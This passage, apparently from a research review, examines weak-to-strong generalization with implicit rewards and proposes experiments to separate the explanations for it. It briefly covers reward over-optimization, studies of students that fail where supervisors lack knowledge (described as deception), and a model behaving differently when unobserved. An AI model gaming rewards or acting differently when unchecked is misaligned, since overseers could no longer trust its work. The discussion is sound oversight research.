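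The study used labels, so this failure may not carry over to implicit rewards. A student that gets worse by imitating a weaker model can still improve by learning from that model's shift, as happened with R1-Distill-7B in mathematics. Repeating the item-by-item analysis for implicit rewards would require sorting items by whether Δ favoured the right answer rather than by whether the small model's own answer was right. One advantage of labels is that a wrong label has a limited effect on the student's target probabilities, whereas a large k amplifies a wrong shift.

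### A good starting point

Two theoretical papers from 2026 analyse how a student's pretraining helps it learn from a flawed supervisor. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) represents the concept to be learned as a direction in a high-dimensional space. The supervisor's direction is wrong but related to the true one. Pretraining gives the student a starting direction, which the student then adjusts to match the supervisor's labels.

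Their main theorem limits the student's expected squared distance from the truth. The limit starts at a value set by the quality of pretraining and moves during training towards a floor:

floor = 7δG/μ + 2φ²/μ²

Here δ is the step size, G measures the random variation between updates, μ measures how strongly the correct part of the signal pulls the student towards the truth, and φ is the supervisor's systematic bias. Smaller steps can make the first term arbitrarily small, but they don't affect the second. The formula therefore makes the same distinction as the unit-conversion example, but also allows for a student that starts with some knowledge.

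The theorem requires the pretraining data to contain a detectable pattern close to the concept, and the supervisor's bias and the training steps to be small enough. Without pretraining, the student fails in this setting even with correct labels, because a random direction in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the true one.

The student is guaranteed to stay close to the truth, but it beats its supervisor only if the supervisor is further from the truth than it is. The training objective doesn't reward the student for beating the supervisor, since a perfect copy of the supervisor would have a loss of zero. In simulations of 2,000 steps, students with a good start quickly became more accurate than the supervisor, then slowly drifted back towards its level of error. Burns and colleagues had also found that stopping training early helped.

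Yao and colleagues also tested real language models at 471 stages of pretraining, using students with about 7 billion parameters and supervisors with 1 billion. The students had to predict which response people would find more helpful or more harmless. Students from the earliest stages did not beat their supervisors. Students from later stages did, and their accuracy then levelled off. Students tended to succeed when a simple linear classifier could easily detect the concept in their internal representations, and this predicted success better than the usual measure of pretraining progress. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that a weak supervisor mostly directs the student to concepts the student already has.

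In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) study this idea for an explicit reward made up of several tasks. For each task, their strong model has learned in pretraining a small subspace that contains the direction of the task's feature, but not the direction itself. The supervisor specializes in one task and has learned a close approximation of that task's direction. They prove that the strong model can learn the direction from the supervisor's scores, and that the number of examples it needs grows with the dimension of the subspace, not of the whole input. If the input has 10,000 dimensions and the subspace has 100, the strong model needs on the order of 100^1.5 = 1,000 examples, leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors. Without the subspace, any method would need on the order of 10,000.

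In this theory, the strong model also keeps its features for other tasks if it has enough neurons for them. Ordinary fine-tuning on the target task can destroy such features when they resemble the target's. But the theory guarantees only that the strong model reaches the supervisor's level of error on the target task, so it learns quickly and stays broadly capable but may not become more accurate than its supervisor on that task. Awano and Suzuki tested their results only on synthetic data.

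Both theories assume that the supervisor's signal is roughly right, so neither covers problems where that signal is unrelated or opposed to the truth.

### Learning the supervisor's intention instead of its answers

The strong model could avoid the small model's errors by inferring the intended task from the small model's answers and then using its own ability to do it. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) analyse when this is possible in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*. They assume that a model's answers come from a mixture of hidden concepts, such as different personas, and that aligning the strong model only requires changing how often it uses each one. The small model's answers show how often each concept should be used, but they also contain errors.

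Two common methods provably cannot reach the right answer in this setting, even with unlimited data. If the strong model trains directly on the small model's answers, it learns their errors too. In label refinement, the strong model reads examples of the small model's answers and then writes its own. This improves the content, but the examples rarely rule out the wrong concepts completely, so some of the new answers still follow those concepts. Refinement works better when the concepts are easy to tell apart.

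An idealized third method does reach the right answer. It identifies which concept the small model's answers express, then uses the strong model's own version of that concept. This works only if the small model's version of each concept is closer to the strong model's version of the same concept than to any of the strong model's other concepts. If the small model's errors are large enough to make one concept look like another, the method will choose the wrong concept.

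Somerstep and colleagues tried all three methods on GPT-4o mini, using answers from several much smaller models to teach it a persona. Direct training made its answers less accurate. Refinement kept them accurate but didn't fully transfer the persona. The third method transferred the persona without reducing accuracy. It grouped GPT-4o mini's own answers into clusters and trained the model on the cluster most similar to the small models' answers. A persona is much easier to recognize than a correct proof, and the researchers say their procedure may not be practical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

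They mention implicit-reward methods but mostly analyse settings where the unaligned small model isn't available. Their framework still suggests an advantage of having it. Suppose that the small and strong models both use the desired persona in 20% of answers, and that alignment raises the small model's share to 80%. If alignment changes nothing else and every answer clearly shows one persona, then Δ is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for every answer in the desired persona and log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 for every other answer. At k = 1, this multiplies the strong model's odds of using the desired persona by 16, from 1:4 to 4:1, so its share also rises to 80%. The strong model does not learn the small model's errors, because Δ is the same for right and wrong answers within a persona.

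This is the best case for implicit rewards. The strong model gets the supervisor's choice of behaviour without its mistakes because Δ contains no judgement about content. The case also shows the limit of implicit rewards, because if alignment had also changed which facts the small model favoured, Δ would include those changes, whether they were right or wrong.

### Misleading cues and changes in the data

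Systematic errors often come from relying on a cue that usually accompanies the right answer. A model that learns to recognize cows from photographs may rely on the grass behind them, and then fail on a cow standing on sand. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, ask when a student corrects this kind of error.

Their theory compares the share of atypical examples, such as cows on sand, in the supervisor's training data (a), in the data it labels for the student (b), and in the test (c). In the simplest case, student and supervisor represent the background in unrelated ways, and the student has plenty of data. Their errors are then proportional to

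supervisor: p + m(c − a)²

student: 1 + m(b − a)²

where p is at least 2 and counts the features the supervisor uses for the background, and m measures how different typical and atypical examples are. If a = b, the student always does better. If a and b differ, it can do worse however much data it has. With p = 2, m = 20, a = 0.4, b = 0.1 and c = 0.5, the supervisor's error is 2.2 and the student's is 2.8. Had the student's data matched the supervisor's, its error would have been 1.

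A student in this case ignores the background and learns the supervisor's average behaviour across typical and atypical examples. That average is most accurate when the student's data has the same mixture of examples as the supervisor's training data. Balancing the student's data can therefore hurt the student when the supervisor learned from unbalanced data. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with image classifiers on four datasets, students of a biased supervisor gained most when their own data had the same imbalance as the supervisor's, and less as it became more balanced.

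To remedy this, they also propose training the student a second time on the examples where it is most confident, with a loss that penalizes disagreement with the labels less. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons. The method doesn't require anyone to know what the misleading cue is, but it relies on the student's confidence being a useful guide.

Other differences between the supervisor's training data and the student's cause similar problems. Jeon and colleagues measured such a difference by how much higher a model's error is on the data the supervisor labels for the student than on the supervisor's own training data. When they introduced a difference, students rarely used their own capabilities as fully as they did without it.

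These studies used labels, and Liu and colleagues' experiments used images, but a similar situation arises with implicit rewards. A small model learns from problems that it can sometimes solve, and researchers then want to use its shift on harder ones. If the theory carries over, it would be safer to train the strong model on the same mixture of problems as the small model and rely on the strong model to generalize, but the hard problems would then get no direct supervision. Implicit rewards can also follow cues in the wording, as the tests with paraphrases showed.

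### Failures where the supervisor lacks knowledge

In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, an early study, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) asked whether a student might behave well where its supervisor is knowledgeable and worse where it isn't. They trained students to be harmless using a weak supervisor's labels, while also training them on a conflicting objective, such as helpfulness. They then looked for examples that these students got wrong but a student trained only for harmlessness got right. They counted a model as knowledgeable about an example if it gave the correct choice at least 75% confidence.

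In almost all of the experiments, some of the new failures were on examples that the strong model knew and the supervisor didn't. The share of these failures grew with the difference in capability between the models. Using a medium-sized model as an intermediate step reduced the problem somewhat.

Yang and colleagues call this deception, but the pattern doesn't require any intention to deceive. The supervisor's labels strongly favour harmlessness when it is confident but hardly favour it at all when it is unsure, so in the unsure cases even a mild conflicting objective can decide the outcome. A larger capability gap also means that more examples are within the strong model's knowledge but outside the supervisor's, so that group would have a larger share of the failures even if they were spread evenly.

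Later results support a milder version of the worry. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that students were less accurate on examples that only the elicited copy got right than on examples that the supervisor also got right. These students had no conflicting objective, so ordinary label errors are enough to make a student less reliable where its supervisor is wrong. Somerstep and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to learn mathematical reasoning from weak models' answers. Neither result shows that a student fails selectively where its supervisor can't notice.

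The same mechanism could operate under an implicit reward. In the earlier example of a dangerous request in technical language, Δ may favour a helpful answer because the small model fails to detect the danger. A safety test would not reveal the problem if the people who designed it could not detect such dangers either.

### Why a higher reward can mean worse answers

Reward over-optimization happens when a model's reward score keeps rising while its true quality falls. Every reward measures quality with some error, so some of the highest-scoring responses score well because they are good and others because the reward overrates them. The harder training selects for high scores, the more the overrated responses matter.

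Random error in the reward does not necessarily lower response quality. Suppose a response's reward is its true quality plus an independent error, and quality and error are both normally distributed across the strong model's responses. Multiplying each response's probability by exp(k × reward) then raises average quality by k times the variance of quality, and average error by k times the variance of the error. Average reward rises by more than average quality, but quality still rises with k. Quality falls only if some bad responses have unusually high rewards.

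A few such responses are enough. Suppose half of the strong model's answers to a problem are ordinary wrong answers with Δ = 0, 49.9% are right answers with Δ = 1, and 0.1% are odd wrong answers with Δ = 3. The table shows the target for several values of k.

| k | Right | Ordinary wrong | Odd wrong | Average Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.9% | 50.0% | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 72.3% | 26.6% | 1.1% | 0.75 |
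| 2 | 80.3% | 10.9% | 8.8% | 1.07 |
| 3 | 53.8% | 2.7% | 43.5% | 1.84 |
| 4 | 14.3% | 0.3% | 85.4% | 2.71 |

At first, the reward makes the model more accurate by removing ordinary mistakes. Accuracy peaks at about 81% when k is 1.84, where the average Δ of the wrong answers catches up with that of the right ones. Beyond that point accuracy collapses, but the average Δ over all answers keeps rising, because its rate of change with k is the variance of Δ, which is never negative. Deciding when to stop therefore requires a measure of correctness independent of the implicit reward.

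An ordinary test of how well the reward judges answers would also miss the odd answers. On a random pair of right and wrong answers from the untrained model, this reward would favour the right one 99.8% of the time. A reward can therefore rank a model's current answers almost perfectly and still be dangerous to optimize.

Such errors could easily come from responses that are unlikely under both small checkpoints, because their log-ratios may be accidental. If three tokens each went from one chance in a million to three in a million, they would add 3.3 to Δ, more than the odd answers needed. At k = 4, they would multiply a response's weight by more than 500,000. Longer responses have more places for such accidents, and a student that writes its own training text will find the responses that score highly and produce them more often.

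Over-optimization could explain why Feng and colleagues sometimes found lower accuracy with higher implicit reward, although their results don't prove that rare overrated responses were the cause. Zhu and colleagues may have avoided the problem at k = 10 because their students train on a fixed set of responses and don't search for new high-scoring ones.

Yao and colleagues saw a related but different drift in long training. Their student drifted towards its supervisor's labels and could do no worse than copy them. A student that optimizes Δ has no such lower limit, because the response with the highest Δ may be one that neither small checkpoint would ever write.

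### Which findings come from implicit rewards

Researchers have tested only part of this directly on students that learn from a policy shift.

| Finding | Evidence from labels or theory | Evidence from implicit rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors average out | Standard statistics; Yao and colleagues' theorem | No separate test |
| The student corrects errors where it already has the knowledge | *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* | Students ahead of their supervisor improved in mathematics, but nobody reported results by item |
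| Subtraction removes errors that both checkpoints share | Follows from the algebra | Feng and colleagues' comparison of imitation with the shift supports it |
| The student learns misleading cues | Liu and colleagues, with images | Blank and colleagues found unwanted traits passing through preference pairs, a close relative of implicit rewards |
| Supervision weakens when the data change | Jeon and colleagues; Liu and colleagues | Lin and colleagues measured lower judging accuracy on unfamiliar data, mostly without training a student |
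| Failures gather where the supervisor lacks knowledge | Yang and colleagues | No test |
| Reward rises while accuracy falls | Follows from the target formula | Feng and colleagues saw it for some model pairs |

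## Experiments that would separate the explanations

Surface habits, reasoning habits, elicitation and judgement of content can all raise a student's average score. They differ in which problems improve, how the small model must be trained to produce the improvement, and which other methods would work equally well. Six kinds of experiment use these differences to separate the explanations, and researchers have already run parts of several.

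### Problems the small model can neither solve nor judge

In the most direct experiment, researchers take two measurements on each problem before training the student. They first sample the small model repeatedly to estimate its success rate. If 300 attempts all fail, the rate is below 1% at 95% confidence. They then collect right and wrong answers from the untrained strong model, match them for length, format and number of checks, and count how often Δ is higher for the right answer. After training, they measure how much the student improved on problems where the small model almost never succeeds and its reward picks the right answer only about 50% of the time.

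The content-judgement explanation predicts no gain on these problems, and larger gains elsewhere as the reward becomes more accurate. The reasoning-habits explanation predicts a gain wherever the student has the skill to benefit. The elicitation explanation predicts a gain only on problems the student sometimes answers correctly before training. The surface-habits explanation predicts no gain except from recovering marks lost to formatting.

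The reward's accuracy on a single problem is hard to measure. With ten right and ten wrong answers, the measured accuracy of a reward at chance has a standard error of 13 points. With fifty of each it is 6 points, but a strong model that succeeds on one attempt in ten needs about 500 attempts to produce fifty right answers. Luck will also make the reward look unable to judge some problems that it can judge. If true accuracies averaged 65% with a standard deviation of 10 points, problems with a measured accuracy of 50% on ten answers of each kind would have a true average of about 59%. Researchers should therefore use half of the answers to each problem to sort the problems, and the other half to confirm that the reward is at chance on the selected group.

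The same answers allow a prediction of how much the reward should help on each problem. Under the target formula, the student's new accuracy is

(sum of exp(kΔ) over right answers) / (sum of exp(kΔ) over all answers)

Suppose the strong model gives two right answers, with Δ of 1 and 0, and two wrong ones, both with Δ of 0. At k = 1, its accuracy should rise from 50% to 65%. If it rises much further, the extra gain must have carried over from other problems or come from the training procedure. The estimate is rough for long solutions, because Δ can differ by tens between answers, and a single answer then dominates the estimate.

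To test for carry-over, researchers can train one student on a mixture that includes hard problems and another on the same mixture without them. If the second student still improves on hard problems, that gain cannot have come from the reward's scores on them. If only the first student improves on them, the scores mattered, and the small pair probably had some judgement that the accuracy test missed.

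### Training small models on style or on correctness

A small model's training data usually mixes style with correctness. To separate them, researchers could train one copy of a small model on pairs of equally correct solutions that differ in headings, length or tone, and another copy on pairs of right and wrong solutions written in the same style. They would then use each copy's implicit reward to train a separate larger model.

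If surface habits explain the usual gains, the student of the style copy should gain as much as a student of an ordinary shift. If content judgement explains them, only the student of the correctness copy should gain, and only where that copy's reward beats chance. Elicitation also predicts gains from the correctness copy, but a few dozen easy pairs should then work almost as well as thousands, because the student only has to learn which of its existing answers people want. Testing for reasoning habits requires a third copy, trained on pairs of wrong solutions in which only one solution checks its steps. If reasoning habits explain the gains, this copy's student should improve too.

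Models can also learn content from pairs of wrong answers. Geng and colleagues cite earlier work in which training models to prefer the wrong answer closer to the truth improved them on a knowledge puzzle and on writing biographies. The wrong solutions for the third copy should therefore be equally wrong.

Matching two solutions in style requires matching more than their length. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2026) describes the style of a response by 101 features, such as how often it uses connectives and how long its sentences are. A classifier that sees only such features should be unable to tell which solution in a matched pair is correct. Rewriting a solution can also fix or introduce mistakes, so researchers would have to recheck the answers.

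The closest existing experiment is in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The method adds a multiple of the difference between two small models' logits to the student's starting logits, then trains the student to match the result on text it generates. In this experiment, both small models are the same untrained 4-billion-parameter model, but one is given a hint with the correct solution and the other a wrong hint in the same format. The difference between their logits should therefore mostly reflect the hints' content. The student, Qwen3-8B, improved from 17.0% to 18.4% on four mathematics contests and from 57.6% to 58.7% on three programming tests. When the logit difference came instead from a small model before and after reinforcement learning, the student reached 51.8% in mathematics.

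The content contrast therefore produced about 4% as much mathematics gain as the reinforcement learning shift. This suggests that most of the larger gain came from something other than knowledge of right answers, but the comparison is loose because reading a hint may change a small model's probabilities much less than hundreds of training steps do. The hint also supplies the correct solution, so even a large gain would not have shown that the small model could judge solutions on its own.

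There is better evidence that a surface habit can pass to the student through a shift and lower its accuracy. *On-Policy Delta Distillation for Multilingual Math Reasoning* (2026) describes subtracting the base model as a way to reduce the influence of that model's stylistic patterns. But the subtraction can't remove a style that the small model picked up in training. On a puzzle called Color Cube, reinforcement learning made Park and colleagues' small model write much shorter answers. Its student also began writing shorter answers and stalled at 52.5% accuracy. When the researchers used the small model's checkpoint from step 30 of training as the reference, after most of the shortening had happened, the student reached 89.5%. On a second puzzle, a later reference raised accuracy from 81.5% to 96.0%.

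These students also learned from checked answers, so a student trained only on the shift might have done worse. Park and colleagues note that a later reference changes the whole shift, not just the part related to length. Moving the reference is still an easy way to test a particular habit, provided the small model acquired it early and quickly.

### Planting an error

Researchers could also test whether content passes through the shift by putting a known mistake into it. They would give two small models the same preference training, except that one model's labels on probability questions would favour the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a coin is "due" to land heads after a run of tails. They would then use each small model's shift to train a student and compare the two students on new probability questions.

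The explanations based on surface habits and reasoning habits predict no difference between the students. The content judgement explanation predicts that the student of the misled model will do worse on this topic but not on others. The elicitation explanation also predicts some harm on this topic, because the fallacy is an answer the student already knows. But it predicts that the harm will spread to other topics, since a student that has learned to give popular answers should also repeat other popular misconceptions.

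The error has to be one the student already makes sometimes. If the student commits the fallacy 20% of the time and the planted shift multiplies the odds of it by ten, the rate rises to 71%. The same shift would raise a falsehood that starts at one in a million to only one in a hundred thousand, which no test would detect. We therefore learn little when a student fails to pick up an outlandish error.

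Researchers could plant the error before the training that produces the shift, so that both small checkpoints have it. If subtraction removes shared mistakes, the student should stay accurate. In a separate test, they could plant something true, such as the solution to a puzzle that the student usually gets wrong. If the student learned it, the shift would have taught correct content, although the small model would be competent on that puzzle.

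### Replacing the shift

A control experiment can keep the training procedure the same and change the information in the reward. The simplest version gives each answer the Δ of another, randomly chosen answer to the same problem. Any gain that remains comes from the procedure. A more informative version swaps scores only between answers with similar length, format and number of checks, which removes judgement of content but keeps any preference for styles or habits. The usual effects should survive this restricted swap if they come from surface or reasoning habits, and disappear if they come from content judgement. If elicitation needs hardly any information, part of the gain should survive even the random swap.

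*Waypoint-OPD* (Hou, Jiang et al., 2026) ran a related control. Its method adds a third checkpoint from the middle of the small model's training. If a token's log-ratio is +0.3 overall, training may have raised it by 0.15 in each half, or raised it by 0.6 in the first half and lowered it by 0.3 in the second. At each position, the method compares the changes from the two halves across the student's likely next tokens. It weights the overall shift by the cosine of the angle between these changes, or by zero if they point in opposite directions.

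The small model was a Qwen3-4B and the student a Qwen3-8B, which averaged 26.0% on seven mathematics contests before training. It reached 56.1% with these weights, 53.5% with equal weights, and 51.2% with the weights shuffled among positions. So the student learned more from the small model at positions where the small model's training had kept to one direction, and discarding the other positions helped even without anyone checking an answer.

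When Hou and colleagues shuffled the weights, the student still scored 25 points above its starting score, because shuffling left the shift intact. Their control therefore doesn't show what the shift contains. The weights could still be useful for sorting problems. If the two halves of training disagreed mostly on problems that the small model never solves, researchers could use that disagreement as a warning sign without needing an answer key.

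Using a shift from another domain would show whether the small model passes on habits or content. A small model trained on programming might teach a student to check its work in mathematics, but it would teach the student little about which theorem applies. Surface habits should also carry over, but without improving accuracy. Elicitation should still work if the student needs only a general push to use abilities it already has.

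Yu and colleagues tested something close to this by training a student on mathematics with a mathematical shift and then giving it science questions. The student's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 38.9% to 56.5%, above the small model's 51.8%. Judgement of mathematical content can hardly explain most of that gain, although some of the questions involve calculation. But a student that only imitated the small model reached 54.4%, so most of the gain didn't depend on using the shift. The student trained on the shift gained less than one point on a test of following instructions.

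Random rewards offer a sharper control in mathematics, where they can raise some models' scores by themselves. *Probe with Participation Trophies* compares training on random rewards with training on correct rewards at many stages of pretraining, and the same recipe would produce the small-model pairs for this control. If a random-reward shift helped the student nearly as much as the real one, elicitation would be the best explanation. The content-judgement explanation predicts no benefit, and the reasoning-habits explanation predicts a small one, since random rewards may strengthen habits that the small model already has.

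A shift can help the student without coming from a reward. Yu and colleagues also used the difference between two untrained models with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, both worse than the student. Doing so raised the student's mathematics average from 17.0% to 23.0%.

The remaining control replaces the small model's shift with the strong model's own, which Zhu and colleagues tried in chat. If the strong model's shift worked as well when each had its best multiplier, the benefit would not depend on anything specific to the small model.

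### Applying the shift to some kinds of tokens

Researchers could set the log-ratios to zero on all but one kind of token: formatting tokens (such as headings and the phrase that introduces the answer), habit tokens (words such as "wait" and "alternatively"), or content tokens (numbers, operations and names). If the surface-habit explanation is right, formatting tokens alone should reproduce most of the full shift's effect. Habit tokens should do so if the reasoning-habit explanation is right, and content tokens if the content-judgement explanation is right. Elicitation leads to no firm prediction, though it would fit a result in which each kind of token gives part of the gain. All the students should have the same KL divergence from their starting point, because otherwise the most numerous kind of token will have an unfair advantage.

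Habit tokens can also reflect judgement of content. Suppose training raised the small model's probability of writing "wait" after mistaken steps but not after correct ones. The log-ratio of "wait" would then show where the mistakes are. Researchers can check for this by comparing that log-ratio after right and wrong steps in the strong model's solutions. They can also shuffle the log-ratios among the places where "wait" is a likely next word, then train the student on the shuffled values. If the student gains as much as before, it learned only to reconsider more often.

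Several studies describe which tokens a shift favours. *On-Policy Delta Distillation* (2026) displays them as word clouds. Yu and colleagues took 200 of the student's mathematics solutions, found the 1% of tokens that each contrast strengthened most, and used an automatic classifier to label the kind of step in which each token occurred. The table gives the percentages for the main kinds of step.

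| Kind of step | All tokens | Most strengthened by the reinforcement learning shift | Most strengthened by correct over wrong hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing the problem | 33.2 | 40.5 | 29.8 |
| Planning | 8.6 | 15.7 | 20.2 |
| Carrying out the plan | 40.7 | 24.0 | 19.6 |
| Checking | 2.4 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Monitoring progress | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Giving the answer | 3.8 | 2.9 | 16.4 |

The reinforcement learning shift favoured planning and checking over calculation, as the explanation based on reasoning habits predicts. A model that has seen the right answer strongly favours the tokens that state it, but the last row shows no such tendency in the trained small model. The table covers only tokens that became more likely, so it would not show a shift that worked by making wrong results less likely. It also can't show which tokens caused the student's improvement, so an experiment that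 restricts the shift is still necessary.

### Comparing the shift with simpler ways to improve

A gain under the shift is stronger evidence if prompting the untrained student, the simplest alternative, doesn't produce the same gain. One prompt could ask for the same style, another could tell the student to check each step and try another approach, and a third could give a few worked examples. If the gain comes from surface habits, the style prompt should match it. If it comes from reasoning habits, the second prompt should recover part of it, and if it comes from elicitation, the worked examples should recover much of it. If it comes from content judgement, none of the prompts should match it.

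This comparison is especially important for the Qwen3 models, which can answer directly or after long reasoning, depending on a setting. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 21.6% on AIME 2024 when Yu and colleagues tested it in direct mode, and 72.5% when Feng and colleagues allowed it about 31,000 tokens per answer. The conditions differed in other ways, but changing the mode can evidently raise the score more than any shift. Yu and colleagues' student also started in direct mode, so much of its rise from 17.0% to 51.8% may have come from recovering an ability it already had.

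Researchers can also draw a thousand solutions from the untrained student for each problem that the trained student newly solves, and check whether any are valid. The elicitation explanation predicts that at least one nearly always will be. The reasoning-habits and content-judgement explanations allow for exceptions, and the surface-habits explanation predicts few newly solved problems in the first place.

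Training the same student on correct rewards shows how much it could have learned. If the shift teaches content only where the small model is competent, correct rewards should give better results mainly on problems the small model can't judge. If the shift teaches only style, it would do worse than correct rewards on all problems. If it teaches habits or draws out abilities the student already has, it could do as well as correct rewards at first, until the student has little more to gain in those ways.

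Park and colleagues ran this comparison with an 8-billion-parameter student and 4-billion-parameter small models on AIME 2024, logic puzzles about liars, and string manipulation. The student averaged 13.2% before training. Averaged over five points during training, it scored 45.4% with correct rewards, 37.8% with Feng and colleagues' method and 49.2% with Yu and colleagues' method. The small models averaged 44.0%. The shift could therefore be as effective as correct rewards, depending on how the student used it. However, averaging over training favours students that improve early, and the student trained with Yu and colleagues' method levelled off near the small models' performance.

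Feng and colleagues report a better result for their own method. A shift from 100 steps of reinforcement learning on a 1.7-billion-parameter model brought a 4-billion-parameter student to 63.5% on AIME 2025, matching direct reinforcement learning. The two comparisons use different models and tasks. Park and colleagues also used the published settings for both methods, although they say the results are sensitive to the strength of the shift.

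Park and colleagues' own method combines the two signals by training the student on checked answers and enlarging the part of each update that lies along the small model's shift. With guidance from a small model that solved only 29% of the liar puzzles, the student soon solved about 88%. The checks determined which answers were correct, so this result is not evidence that the shift contained that information. They also measured the angle between the shift and the update from checked answers. During training, the angle moved towards 90 degrees, at which the update has no component along the shift. This is what one would expect if the student had already learned what it could from the small model and was learning other things from the checks.

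### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose researchers ran several of these experiments on one student that starts with 60% accuracy on problems where the small model's reward can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, and 30% on problems where it does no better than chance. The table gives invented changes in accuracy, in percentage points, that each explanation might predict if it alone were correct. The last two columns compare the student of a misled small model with the student of a correctly trained one.

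| Explanation | Problems the reward can judge | Problems it can't judge | Can't judge, habit tokens only | Can't judge, random-reward shift | Topic with planted error | Other misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface habits | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasoning habits | +6 | +8 | +7 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Elicitation | +6 | +8 | +3 | +6 | −10 | −6 |
| Content judgement | +12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −25 | 0 |
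| Invented result | +8 | +5 | +4 | +1 | −9 | 0 |

In the invented result, the student gained 5 points on problems that the reward couldn't judge, so content judgement can't be the whole explanation. Habit tokens alone produced 4 of those points and the random-reward shift only 1, which favours reasoning habits over elicitation. The planted error did harm only in its own topic, so some content passed through as well. The whole row is roughly 60% of the reasoning-habits row plus 35% of the content-judgement row.

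A student like this would have improved beyond the small model's competence, but only by learning to work better. It would also have learned some of the small model's judgements, including the wrong ones.

### How many problems the experiments need

Small tests can't distinguish results like these. Suppose researchers want to detect a rise in accuracy from p₁ to p₂, with one attempt per problem and different problems for the two students. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the 5% significance level, each student needs about

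n = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

problems, where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal distribution. For a rise from 30% to 38%, this gives 7.85 × 0.4456 / 0.0064, or about 550 problems in each arm.

Testing both students on the same problems is more efficient, because only the problems on which they differ matter. If exactly one of them is right on a share s of the problems and their accuracies differ by d, the number needed is about

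n = 7.85 · (s − d²) / d²

With s at 20%, detecting a difference of 8 points takes about 240 problems, and detecting one of 5 points takes about 620. Comparing 4 points from habit tokens with 1 point from random rewards means detecting a 3-point difference, which takes about 1,700. Averaging many attempts at each problem reduces that number. If the difference between the two students then had a standard deviation of 20 points across problems, about 350 problems would be enough.

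Finding the problems could take the most work. If the small model can neither solve nor judge just 5% of a collection, researchers must sort about 4,800 problems to obtain 240. AIME provides 30 problems a year. Researchers should also repeat each training run with different random seeds, because using more problems doesn't measure how much the result varies between runs.

### When nobody can judge the answers

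All of these experiments need an answer key, so they can't test the method where it would be most valuable, on problems that no person or program can judge. Agreement between several models is a poor substitute for a key because models often make the same mistakes.

The usual substitute is problems that the experimenters can check but the small model can't. The small model stands in for the human supervisor, and the experimenters withhold the answers until the end. Contest mathematics suits this approach well. Formal proofs could extend it further, since a program can check a proof that few people could follow.

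It is hard to keep the answers hidden, because researchers use scores based on them to choose the shift multiplier, the length of training and the checkpoint to report. Hou and colleagues chose each student's checkpoint by its accuracy on AIME 2024, which was also one of their seven tests. If ten checkpoints were equally good and their measured scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score would overstate the truth by about 3 points on average. More importantly, a supervisor without an answer key couldn't choose a checkpoint this way. A realistic experiment would fix every setting using only problems that the small model can judge, then score the student on the hard problems once.

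Even a careful experiment on contest problems would leave some things untested. The strong model has probably seen solutions to similar problems in pretraining, which it would lack for a question that nobody has answered. Habits that help on problems with a single checkable answer, such as checking arithmetic, may help less on open questions, such as the risks of a policy. The strong model might also behave differently when it can tell that nobody is able to check its work, and an experiment in which somebody always can would not reveal this.
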